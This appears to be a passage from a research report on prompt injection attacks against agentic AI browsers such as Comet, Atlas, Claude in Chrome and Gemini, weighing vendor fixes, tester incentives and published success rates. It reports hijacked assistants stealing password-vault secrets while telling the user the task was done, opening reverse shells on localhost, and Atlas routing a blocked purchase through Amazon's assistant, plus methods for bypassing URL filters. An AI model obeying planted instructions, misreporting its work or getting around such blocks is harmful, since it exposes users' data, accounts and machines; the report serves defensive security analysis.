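Perplexity's fix was a rule in Comet's code that stopped the assistant from opening local file addresses, though users could still open them. This was stronger than making the browser recognise a particular attack, which may be all that earlier repairs did. Zenity Labs praised Perplexity for treating its own assistant as untrusted and wrote that no prompt could now give the assistant access to the user's files.

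That was too optimistic. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later overview of the firm's research, reports two bypasses. The first, from January, used a variant of the file address that displays a document's source code. The second, which probably came after Zenity declared the repair successful on 13 February, added an ending to the address that the filter did not expect. Zenity says it reported the bypasses to Perplexity, but as of late November 2026 the page mentioned no fix for the second.

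Both bypasses suggest that the rule compared the text of an address with a pattern. The same location can have several addresses, like the login addresses with and without a dot in Brave's Reddit attack. A more robust rule would check what the browser is about to load, after it has interpreted the address.

The episode also shows a limit of fixed rules. Planted text can't make ordinary software drop a rule, but it can give the assistant an address that the software fails to recognise. A list of forbidden addresses, like the one Opera uses for high-risk sites, lets anything unrecognised through. Dia's provenance rule should instead refuse any address it hasn't seen, however the attacker spells it.

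The first fix took 93 days and the working one 112, about as long as Perplexity had needed for HashJack. Zenity extended its publication deadline from 90 to 120 days so that users would have a fix first. The account of Perplexity's response, including that it reproduced the flaw and rated it critical, comes from Zenity, which has no obvious reason to flatter the company. We know the first fix was incomplete only because Zenity retested it, and those retests make this one of the better-documented repairs in Comet's history.

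### The password vault

In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password, whose browser extension lets Comet users log in to sites more easily. Zenity Labs' companion article, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, describes an attack on these users that exploits the easier login through a calendar invitation.

In the researchers' setup, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to 1Password's website without asking. Following the planted instructions, Comet's assistant opened the vault, searched for an entry, revealed its password and sent it out as part of a web address. It then told the user it had dealt with her meeting.

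The researchers then took over the whole account. The assistant changed the account password, with the extension filling in the old one, and copied the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires for logins on a new device. 1Password designed the key to stop an intruder who has stolen only the password, but it does not stop an assistant already working inside the user's session. A second login factor would have kept the attacker from using the stolen account, but not stopped the assistant from reading out individual passwords.

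Three weeks after the report, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product and treated it as a general risk of AI-assisted browsing. On 30 January 2026 it published an advisory and offered two settings. One turns off automatic sign-in to its website, and the other makes the extension ask before filling in a password. The extension asks in a window that the assistant can't see, so the assistant can't approve its own request.

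Perplexity responded on 13 February with better detection of this attack, stricter confirmation rules and a setting that blocks the assistant from sites the user chooses. Zenity considers the site block the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But Comet users have to enter each site themselves, and 1Password's two settings are also off by default.

For protection against the vault attack, users who have changed no settings depend on the improved detector and on confirmation requests. Zenity does not report how often the attack still worked against these, so it is too strong to call the vault attack fixed, though press reports have treated the matter as closed. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, for example, covers both attacks and says that, according to Zenity, a fix came in February 2026.

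In both cases, Perplexity's measures protect the source of the data. Both attacks sent the data out by having the assistant open an address that contained it, a method the April 2025 audit and HashJack had already used. Zenity reports no new limit on which addresses the assistant may open. If Perplexity didn't add one, an attacker who finds another source of private data can probably still send it out this way.

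### Into the user's machine

Zenity presented a larger set of attacks, called PleaseFix, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Comet, Atlas, Microsoft's Edge, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome as targets. Zenity says the attacks reached every major agentic browser it tested. It does not say which other browsers it tested or how many attempts each attack took.

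The most serious result for Comet involved programs on the user's own computer. Developers often run databases and other tools that a browser can reach at localhost, the address a computer uses for itself. Many of these tools have weak protection or none, because nobody outside the machine is supposed to reach them. Comet's assistant opened localhost pages freely. It used two programs for running AI models locally to start a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the computer.

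Google and Microsoft had tried to keep their assistants away from localhost, but Zenity says it quickly got past both restrictions. Gemini also gave the attacker a shell, and Edge corrupted a database. Most people run no tools on localhost, so the attack mainly threatens developers, whose machines tend to hold valuable credentials. Zenity says it told all three companies about the attack and does not report any fix.

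Another group of attacks used the browsing history. With one click, by the user or the assistant, an attacker could add false entries that the assistant later treated as facts about the user. Trail of Bits had shown in January that history pollution could be used to embarrass someone, and Zenity used it to steer the assistant. On Gemini, the false entries led the assistant to delete running servers from an Amazon cloud account. The entries remain until the user clears her history, so the attack can take effect long after she has left the hostile page, and a scan of the page she has open would miss it.

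Zenity demonstrated this on Gemini, Edge and Atlas and says it affects any agentic browser with access to the history. Comet's assistant can search the history, so it is a plausible target, but Zenity lists no such attack on Comet.

The two remaining groups targeted large laboratories. In OpenAI's Atlas, a comment under a post on X made the assistant send phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another test, the assistant put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so the assistant asked Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, to place the order.

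Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, leaked a user's email and Google Drive files after she asked it to summarize her inbox. Zenity says the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

Zenity reported these attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic between December 2025 and January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that both remained unpatched. OpenAI had acknowledged the report, and Anthropic had marked it "informative", a label bounty programmes usually give to reports they don't think require a fix. OpenAI said in December 2025 that injection flaws in agentic browsers are "unlikely to ever" be fully solved, as CyberScoop noted.

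### Phishing pages that improve with each refusal

In Guardio's later study, Comet's assistant refused crude phishing pages but fell for a polished one. A short summary on the website Tech Jacks Solutions, which combines research by Guardio, Trail of Bits and Zenity Labs, mentions phishing pages optimised with a GAN, a pair of models trained against each other, one producing examples and the other judging them. According to the summary, the assistant's detailed reasoning gave attackers feedback.

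That part of the summary most likely describes Guardio's work. If Comet's assistant explains that a page looks suspicious because of its address or a missing logo, the attacker can change those details and try again. Perplexity's detector avoids this mistake by leaving the planted text out of its block message. An assistant that didn't explain its refusals would give attackers less help, but users would lose a way to see why it refused.

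According to the summary, the attacks took less than four minutes from start to finish. It is unclear from the summary which team measured this or whether the time includes developing the attack.

Like Guardio's fake shop, a convincing phishing page is fraud and not injection, so a detector like BrowseSafe may find nothing on it.

### Failed fixes, new routes and shared weaknesses

| Finding | When tested | What it shows |
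|---|---|---|
| Comet's file block, first bypass | January 2026 | A fix that failed |
| Comet's file block, second bypass | Probably after 13 February 2026 | A fix that failed |
| Calendar invitation leading to local files | By October 2025 | A new carrier and a new target |
| Calendar invitation leading to the password vault | By November 2025 | A new target |
| Local developer tools | Not stated; published in 2026 | A new target, shared by Comet, Gemini and Edge |
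| Invented history entries | Not stated; published in 2026 | A new entry point, shown on Gemini, Edge and Atlas |
| Trail of Bits' attacks on unnamed browsers | Not stated; published in January 2026 | A weakness common to several vendors |
| LayerX's puzzle game | By October 2025 | A weakness common to six products |
| Guardio's polished phishing page | Not stated | Fraud without an injection |

Only the two bypasses show that a specific fix failed. These reports don't describe anyone repeating Brave's Reddit attack, HashJack or CometJacking on a 2026 version of Comet, so the fixes for those attacks may well still work.

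The attack was only partly new. None of the earlier reports described an attack on Comet through the calendar, but the planted text imitated the browser's own system messages, which had already worked in the April 2025 audit. Perplexity had known about that weakness for six months when Zenity reported the invitation. The same deception worked again because it arrived by a new route, and Comet can read many other things that strangers write.

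None of these reports describes testing a hostile calendar invitation on Neon or on Dia, whose assistant also reads calendars. LayerX's game worked on six products, including Fellou, the only one of these three browsers that a researcher named in an attack published that year.

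## How much weight do findings by rivals and security firms bear?

The published attacks are good evidence that someone could hijack an assistant under the conditions the researchers describe, but much weaker evidence of how often attacks work or how many people they have harmed. Nearly all the testers had something to gain from an alarming result. But vendors confirmed many of the findings, and Trail of Bits, which Perplexity was paying, reported much the same findings as Perplexity's competitors did.

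### What the testers stood to gain

Brave's browser competes with Comet, Neon and Dia. In the article that disclosed the Reddit attack, Chaikin and Sahib said Brave was developing its own agent. Brave released that agent for early testing in December 2025, about six weeks after its article on Neon. In the announcement, Brave cited the flaws it had found in other browsers as proof that agentic browsing is hard to secure. The research also brought publicity, and Sahib lists ten articles and blog posts about it and writes that the work "shaped the conversation in 2025".

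LayerX, SquareX, Guardio, Zenity and Lasso sell protection against the kinds of attacks they publish. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes a flaw in Comet, invites readers to secure their AI browser with SquareX, and ends with a product description.

Trail of Bits had the opposite incentive when it audited Comet, because a consultancy wants to satisfy its clients. It still reported four injection techniques that could steal a user's email.

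In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsing products at the University of Washington. They sell no browser or security product, but gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the work. They placed Microsoft's Edge among the safer products, mainly because its assistant could not type into web pages. They have published their test pages, so others can check the result.

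### How an interest can distort a finding

A tester with a stake in the results can report only true findings and still mislead readers through its choice of targets. Brave's 2025 series named Comet, Fellou and Neon, all from smaller firms. Chaikin and Sahib called prompt injection a problem for the whole category of AI browsers, but readers who saw only those three names could easily conclude that it was a problem specific to smaller firms.

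Sellers of protection also have a reason to exaggerate severity. PPC Land repeated a claim by security firms that Comet is "up to 85% more vulnerable" to phishing and web attacks than Chrome. The number probably comes from LayerX's phishing test, in which Comet blocked 7% of the pages and Chrome about 46%. Comet therefore blocked 85% fewer pages:

(46 − 7) / 46 ≈ 0.85

But vulnerability depends on how many pages get through, which rose from about 54 in a hundred to 93, an increase of 72%. That is serious, but it concerns known phishing pages, not prompt injection. Akamai's *9 Best AI Browsers of 2025* describes Atlas users as nearly 90% more vulnerable, probably by the same arithmetic.

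Akamai, a large security company, also credits CometJacking to "Akamai research", although LayerX published it. Treating the two firms as independent sources would count one finding twice.

Akamai's *Brave Leo Security Risks and Vulnerabilities* lists the risks of Leo, Brave's assistant, with a protective measure for each. It warns that Leo reads hidden parts of web pages, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that it did not. Akamai may have been describing another version, but it also wrongly calls Anthropic's Claude an open-source model.

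Testers can also benefit from publishing quickly, since the first to publish gets the press coverage. SquareX went public 15 days after it says it reported its finding, and Brave initially gave Opera only a week, then agreed to wait. Short deadlines can leave users exposed, but they don't affect whether a finding is correct.

### The finding that Perplexity called fake

SquareX's dispute with Perplexity in November 2025 shows how hard it can be to judge a demonstration from outside. Comet had two built-in extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser. One carried out the assistant's actions, and the other collected and processed browser data. Neither appeared in Comet's list of extensions, so users could not switch them off.

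SquareX found that the extension behind the assistant could start programs on the user's computer, which browsers normally prevent. The extension could do this through an interface for MCP, the connection standard that Neon later adopted.

The extensions accepted messages only from pages under perplexity.ai, so an attacker had to control such a page or one of the extensions. In SquareX's video, the researchers replaced the data-collecting extension with an imitation, which they loaded by hand in the browser's developer mode. The imitation put a script into a Perplexity page, and the script passed a command to the assistant's extension. That extension then started WannaCry, ransomware that locks files until the victim pays.

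The attacker's code sent commands directly to Comet's software instead of planting text for a model to follow. This was therefore not a prompt injection, and neither an injection detector nor a better-trained model would have helped.

Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. Its fuller replies are in that article, Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* and SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*.

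| Disputed point | SquareX | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstration | Loading the extension by hand was only one way to reach the interface | A person did what SquareX attributes to Comet |
| The user's consent | No request for permission appeared, and nobody had set up a local tool | Users set up local tools themselves and confirm further commands |
| The report | Sent on 4 November; no reply | A link to a Google document that staff could not open; SquareX never granted access |
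| The risk | Anyone who took over a Perplexity page could control users' computers | It would take a phished employee with access to the live product, a risk every technology firm faces |

Shortly after SquareX published its findings on 19 November, Perplexity released an unannounced update. SquareX's demonstration then failed with the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity acknowledged the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". Its spokesperson said the publicity might lead others to try attacks of their own.

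Perplexity had a point about the video, because an attacker who can persuade someone to turn on developer mode and load a hostile extension has other ways to harm them. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another security vendor, said the attack had to clear "a significant bar", according to Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*.

SquareX's main complaint was that the interface could do too much. A hijacked website normally endangers users' accounts on that site. If SquareX was right, a hijacked Perplexity page could also have run programs on the computers of Comet users who opened it. Perplexity's reply was about how likely such an attack was, which depends partly on internal safeguards that SquareX could not assess.

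Perplexity and SquareX may both have described the consent process as they saw it. Perplexity was probably describing the normal steps for adding a local tool, while SquareX's script called the interface directly and skipped them. The error message after the update suggests that the interface now checks whether the user has enabled local tools. If it had checked before, SquareX's demonstration should have failed from the start, so the update supports SquareX's account of consent.

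No named third party has confirmed the attack. SquareX says that three outside researchers reproduced it, but the press reports don't identify them.

A later finding supports SquareX's concern about the trust Comet places in Perplexity's own pages. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the firm Forever Security published a technique that lets a malicious extension with ordinary permissions take over a browser's AI assistant. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome as affected. According to *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, Comet trusted a Perplexity test site with weaker protection than the main one. Through that site, Weizman's extension made the assistant open the victim's mail, summarise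 it and send the summary out. It could also read local files.

The victim still had to install the extension, and Хакер doesn't report that the extension could start programs. But Weizman earned $20,500 in bounties for the five flaws, so at least some vendors took the general problem seriously. Хакер reports fixes for Chrome and Edge but mentions none for Comet or Neon.

The SquareX case matters for prompt injection because it helps show that Perplexity's denials are weak evidence that Comet is safe. The company called the research fake but disabled the interface within about a day. It had also dismissed CometJacking before saying it had patched the flaw, and in both cases it said the researchers had not answered its questions. An update is better evidence that a flaw was real, although a cautious company may also switch off a feature that was never a serious danger.

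### Why most of the findings are credible

The strongest support for these findings comes from the vendors, who had an incentive to deny the flaws. Perplexity rated both HashJack and Zenity's attack on local files as critical, and Opera reproduced Brave's attack on Neon and fixed the flaw.

Testers with conflicting interests also reached the same result. Brave wanted to win users from Comet, Zenity wanted to sell protection, and Trail of Bits was working for Perplexity, but all three got private data out of Comet by planting text for the assistant to read. Perplexity's researchers reported in 2026 that a persistent attacker usually got past their newest detector.

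The university test adds evidence from people with no product to sell. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built web pages about the favourite animals of a fictional Alice and asked each assistant what she liked. Some pages displayed a page from a different site inside a frame. If the assistant named an animal mentioned only in the frame, it had read content that the same-origin policy keeps separate from the main page. The assistants in Comet, Atlas's agent mode, Chrome and Claude for Chrome all did this.

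A hostile advertisement in such a frame could therefore try to make the assistant copy out the surrounding page. The researchers completed this attack only on Atlas, but they showed that the conditions for it existed in Comet. Comet's assistant also combined facts about Alice from different sites and earlier conversations, so a false statement on one site could resurface in a later answer about another site.

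Perplexity had not replied when the researchers finished their paper, and the University of Washington later reported that it had declined the report.

### What the findings leave open

In the same study, Comet's assistant refused a simple instruction planted on a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner repeated failed attempts at least three times, which is more than many testers report. But three attempts would usually miss an attack that works only one time in ten, as Opera said Brave's did on Neon. One success proves that an attack is possible, but without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell a reliable attack from one that rarely works. Most of the reports on Comet, Dia, Neon and Fellou omit that number. Testers also tend to publish their successes, so readers can't work out from the reports how often these browsers resist attacks.

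The results are also hard to compare, because each team chose its own payloads, accounts and browser versions, and the Trail of Bits study of January 2026 doesn't name the products.

Researchers' success rates would be roughly comparable if they tested every browser with the same rule for success and the same number of attempts. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a benchmark with such a rule, in which an attack succeeds only if the assistant leaks specified fictional private information from one web page to another. A second model judges this from a record of the assistant's actions. An attack fails if the assistant notices and refuses it, or leaks the wrong information.

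### Are there real victims?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone losing money or data because planted text hijacked Comet, Dia, Neon or Fellou. People do plant instructions for AI systems on live websites, but most known examples are crude.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, for typical injection phrases. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people then checked the results. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away.

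A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to delete files on the user's machine. Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number. The archive also leaves out most social media, and it can't contain the emails and calendar invitations that carried several of the attacks on Comet.

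Security firms describe a more serious threat than Google does. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, links hidden web content to "high-impact fraud". According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the team documented 22 techniques in March 2026, along with the first observed attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. That attempt targeted a company's review system, not someone using an agentic browser. Google's calmer account may reflect its own interest, because it puts an AI agent in Chrome.

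Perplexity's data show that browser agents do encounter such text. But the injections that Chen and colleagues collected from live sites seldom worked in their tests until the automated attacker revised them.

In November 2025 Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet's users. Large-scale theft would probably have led to complaints by now, so the lack of known victims counts against the most alarming predictions. It is weak evidence against rare or targeted attacks, because a victim may see only an ordinary summary. If someone breaks into her account a week later, she will probably blame a phishing email or a leaked password.

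### Does Brave follow its own advice?

Brave's agent, called AI browsing, is an experimental feature of its assistant Leo. Brave first offered it in Nightly, the browser's test version, and had extended it to all release channels by May 2026. Users still have to turn it on in a settings page for experimental features.

The most important safeguard is a separate browser profile, which gives the agent its own cookies and site data so that it doesn't inherit the user's logged-in sessions. With one, Brave's Reddit attack on Comet would not have reached an open mailbox. The protection weakens once the user logs in to a shop or webmail in that profile, which many useful tasks require.

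A second model, the "alignment checker", compares each response from the agent's model with what the user asked for. It does not receive the page's text directly, so a hostile page can't simply include instructions for it. Brave acknowledges that a page could still deceive the checker by influencing the agent's response. The agent also can't open the browser's settings, unencrypted pages, the Chrome extension store or sites that Google Safe Browsing has flagged.

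Brave recommended four safeguards after its attack on Comet. Its own agent clearly has two of them, isolation and an independent check of actions, but follows the advice on user confirmation less closely. The agent asks the user only when the checker flags an action as suspicious, not before every sensitive action, so confirmation depends on a model's judgment.

Brave reasonably argues that people who see too many prompts learn to ignore them, but Perplexity could have made the same argument.

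Brave doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection, and on its help page it advises people to use its agentic browsing feature "with caution and avoid sensitive tasks". Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) judged that the safeguards could somewhat reduce the risks, but it summarised the safeguards without testing them.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Leo, Brave's AI assistant. It would not type text into a page even when the user asked, so they were almost certainly testing the ordinary assistant and not the agent. Their advice to users, that Brave, Edge and Firefox have weaker agentic features but stronger security, is therefore not evidence that AI browsing is safe.

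Outsiders can test Brave's agent more easily than Comet, because Brave's code is open and the company promised double its usual bounty for valid flaws in the early release. No outside researcher appears to have published a successful attack on the agent or a systematic test that it passed.

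## Do the smaller firms defend less well than the large AI laboratories?

The large laboratories measure and describe their defences more thoroughly than the smaller firms do, but the public evidence doesn't show that the laboratories' browsers are safer. Anthropic publishes how often planted instructions take over its browser agent, and Google and OpenAI have described automated systems that attack their own agents. Perplexity has published comparable research, but not how often attacks on Comet succeed. The Browser Company and Opera have published far less.

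Researchers have seldom tried the same attack on products from both smaller firms and large laboratories, and where they did, products from both groups failed. For example, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX's puzzle game worked on both OpenAI's Atlas and Comet. Such tests show that an attack can work, but not how often, so they can't be used to rank the products.

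### Six things an outsider can check

An empty cell means that the firm appears to have published nothing on the point.

| | Perplexity | The Browser Company | Opera | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate in a browser | 84% of tasks, for a small test agent with Perplexity's detector (October 2026) | | About 10%, for one attack on Neon (October 2025) | | | 0% with safeguards, 3.7% without (July 2026) |
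| Automated attack generation | An attacker that revises failed attempts, used in research | | | Generated hostile test sites | An attacker trained on its own successes | Internal automated attackers |
| Limits enforced outside the model | Block on local files; sites the user blocks | Approval before writing; limit on addresses fetched | Block on high-risk sites | Confirmation on listed sites; only public addresses | Only public addresses; mode without logins | Administrators' list of approved sites |
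| Bounty terms | Programme on Bugcrowd | Programme on HackerOne | Programme on Bugcrowd | Up to $20,000 for serious flaws in the agent | | Live contests against new models |
| Outside audit of the browser | Trail of Bits, April 2025 | Yearly; results unpublished | | | | |
| Time from report to fix | Up to 19 days, 111 days and 112 days | | 6 days | Declined to fix HashJack | Zenity's reports open after six months | Zenity's reports open after six months |

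Perplexity appears to be the only one of the six with a published outside audit of its browser's assistant. The audit came out too late to be included in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which criticized Comet for minimal safety disclosure.

Opera's hundreds of pen-tests may include outside audits, but Opera doesn't say who carried them out. OpenAI invites researchers to report flaws, but its posts about Atlas don't give bounty terms. Google's reward is the only one with a stated amount for this kind of flaw. Its practical value depends on which reports Google accepts, and Google had classed HashJack's false answers as intended behaviour.

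### How much Anthropic's figures prove

Anthropic's newest detailed browser figures are in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, supplied the attacks. Anthropic ran them in 129 test environments, with ten attempts in each, using Claude Cowork, its product that can work in a browser. A program in each environment checked whether the attack succeeded.

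| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments breached without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

The safeguards are probes that scan what the model reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they run. The safeguards made far more difference than the choice of model. Attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in almost a third of attempts without them and in one of 1,290 attempts with them. Claude Cowork always runs at least the probes, so the unprotected condition exists only for testing.

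A result of zero still leaves room for some successes. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,290 attempts that gives

3 / 1,290 ≈ 0.2%.

But ten attempts in one environment are not really independent. Counting each environment once gives an upper bound of 3/129, so an attacker might still breach up to about 2% of similar environments within ten attempts.

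The choice of attacks matters more than this arithmetic. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with its best safeguards of the time, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. By August 2026 its newer models had resisted every attack in that test, so Anthropic retired it, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Newer, stronger attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards, about 12 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had also changed the model's thinking setting and the way it graded the results, so the attacks may not account for the whole increase. The 0% rates of 2026 could look just as optimistic once red-teamers find better attacks. One current model, Claude Fable 5, already had a rate of 0.3% with all safeguards on.

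Perplexity's researchers also tested one of these models, Claude Sonnet 5. Chen and colleagues' automated attacker took it over in 31% of tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. In Anthropic's test, red-teamers' attacks breached 7% of the environments within ten attempts. Neither test included the safeguards that Anthropic puts around the model in its products, so most of the difference must come from the attacker, the tasks and the number of attempts.

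This is why the three rates in the table can't be ranked. Opera measured one attack by Brave. Perplexity let an attacker keep revising the attack, and published a result that was bad for its own detector. Another firm may have no bad result to publish only because it hasn't run such a test.

Anthropic's openness isn't typical of the large laboratories either. VentureBeat compared their safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic tested prompt injection in four settings, including the browser. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks through connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services. Google published no injection result for its Gemini 3 models. In publishing attack success rates for a browser, Anthropic differs from both the other laboratories and the smaller firms.

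### What Google and OpenAI built

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's defences as it prepared to let its Gemini assistant act on web pages. One Gemini model reads the page and proposes each action. A second, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's request and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. Brave's agent has a similar checker.

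Google also wants to limit which sites the agent can use for each task, with one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function that receives no page content chooses the sites. If Anna asked for a summary of hotel reviews, her webmail should be on neither list. When the model writes a web address itself, fixed software lets the agent open it only if the address is already known and public. This check would have blocked the request HashJack used to send out a customer's bank details.

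The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in a study last updated in April 2026, still found Chrome's assistant reading frames from other sites, which the full design would hide from the model. Another possible reason is that they tested an assistant the new limits did not yet cover. Parker says Google uses the success rate of its automated attacks to guide every engineering change, but he doesn't publish that rate.

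OpenAI went furthest in automating the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it is rewarded for success. The attacker proposes a text to plant and sends it to a simulator, which works out how Atlas's agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the text several times before settling on a final version. Real attackers outside OpenAI never see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage over them.

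In one attack found this way, a user with a malicious email in her inbox asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and instead sent her chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI does not report how often attacks succeeded before or after, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

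Perplexity's researchers used a similar attacker, but the company can train only its own detector on the results, not the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Comet's users may choose.

OpenAI's other relevant measure depends less on the model. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the agent may load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded exactly that address. The crawler would not have recorded an address with Anna's email attached, so the agent would have to try another site or Anna would see a warning. OpenAI rejected a plain list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect the browser to a hostile one, as in Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet.

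Dia's URL provenance rule targets the same leak and needs no index of the web, so a small company can implement it. Perplexity, which runs a search engine, could presumably also build a check like OpenAI's.

### Attackers got past the laboratories' defences too

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found four assistants that read frames from other sites, and three of them came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zenity's attacks of August 2026 reached products from all three firms as well as Comet.

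Anthropic's browser extension also had a flaw much like CometJacking. According to the security vendor Penligent, the firm Koi reported in March 2026 that any website could place a prompt in Claude's side panel as if the user had typed it. The extension accepted the prompt because of where it came from, without checking that the user had asked for anything.

Announced safeguards can also fail to activate. When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described a "watch mode" that stops the agent on sensitive sites if the user looks away. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) describes trying it on GitHub and a banking site. Atlas carried on both times after he switched to another application. He had a higher opinion of the logged-out mode, in which the agent has none of the user's logins.

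The large laboratories haven't fixed reported flaws faster either, at least in the published cases. Perplexity took 112 days to fix its file access, and the fix later failed, but the flaws Zenity found in Atlas and Claude in Chrome were still unpatched after at least six months, according to SecurityWeek. Android Authority reported in late June that most of the six vendors in the puzzle-game test had not fixed the problem.

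OpenAI and Anthropic also received reports of a related kind of flaw at the same time. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Forever Security tested the small browsers built into five AI programming tools and found ways for a page or file to reach the developer's computer. Most of these flaws were not injections, but they went through a similar reporting process. OpenAI had not replied about its tool Codex 94 days after the report, and the flaw was still open. Anthropic declined the report on Claude Desktop, reasoning that developers are asked whether they trust a project's folder. It then accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, had filed a day later. Cursor, which none of the three laboratories makes, released a fix in three weeks but never answered the researchers.

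These times cover only the flaws that outsiders chose to publish. OpenAI says it found and fixed the attacks behind its December update itself, and a laboratory with a large testing team may fix many others without disclosing them. Perplexity and Opera may do the same. Trail of Bits did not name the products it attacked for its January 2026 study, so they can't be counted for or against either group.

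### What a startup inherits from its model supplier

Comet and Neon rely on the laboratories' models, and so does Aria, Opera's other assistant, according to Akamai's *Opera Aria Security Whitepaper*. When a laboratory trains a model to ignore planted instructions, startups that use the model get that training without paying for the research.

Smaller firms that build on a large laboratory's model don't necessarily get its other defences. Anthropic describes its probes and action classifier, which cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, as parts of its own products. A browser company that builds on the same model has to supply its own equivalent. OpenAI says it gave its specially trained browser agent to Atlas users, but doesn't say whether other companies could use it.

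The protection a startup inherits also depends on the model it picks. For Opus 5's system card, Anthropic ran a benchmark of 1,130 attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or call other tools. The benchmark was built with the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

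| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Resistance to prompt injection therefore varies a great deal between laboratories, and between models from the same laboratory. A browser running on Luna would start with much weaker defenses than one running on Opus 5. Anthropic has an interest in this ranking, although it didn't build the benchmark alone. The benchmark also doesn't test browsers themselves, and Anthropic says the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable because Gray Swan used that model to collect the attacks.

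Chen and colleagues' tests only partly match this order, because Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 swapped places once the attacker could revise its attacks. A browser company that relied on one published test could easily choose a poor model.

### Does money explain the difference?

Larger companies can spend more on security, which could explain any gap, but this is hard to test because none of the six firms appears to publish what it spends on protecting its browser. Stuckey said at the launch of Atlas that OpenAI was continuing to invest heavily. Two months later, Fortune (2025) quoted him on "investing heavily" in automated attacks and rapid responses. Neither statement included a sum.

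The available substitutes are weak. A company's total staff includes salespeople and researchers who never work on injection. Funding depends on what investors or buyers expect a business to earn, so Atlassian's $610 million purchase of The Browser Company doesn't show how many engineers work on Dia's assistant. Published research is closer to the subject, but it reflects willingness to publish as much as effort. By that measure, Perplexity, which publicly released its BrowseSafe detector and benchmark, would rank above Google, which does not publish its success rates.

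The few directly comparable results also show little relation to company size. In LayerX's phishing test, Atlas, made by one of the richest AI companies, did slightly worse than Comet. Dia, made by one of the smallest firms in the comparison, did about as well as Chrome.

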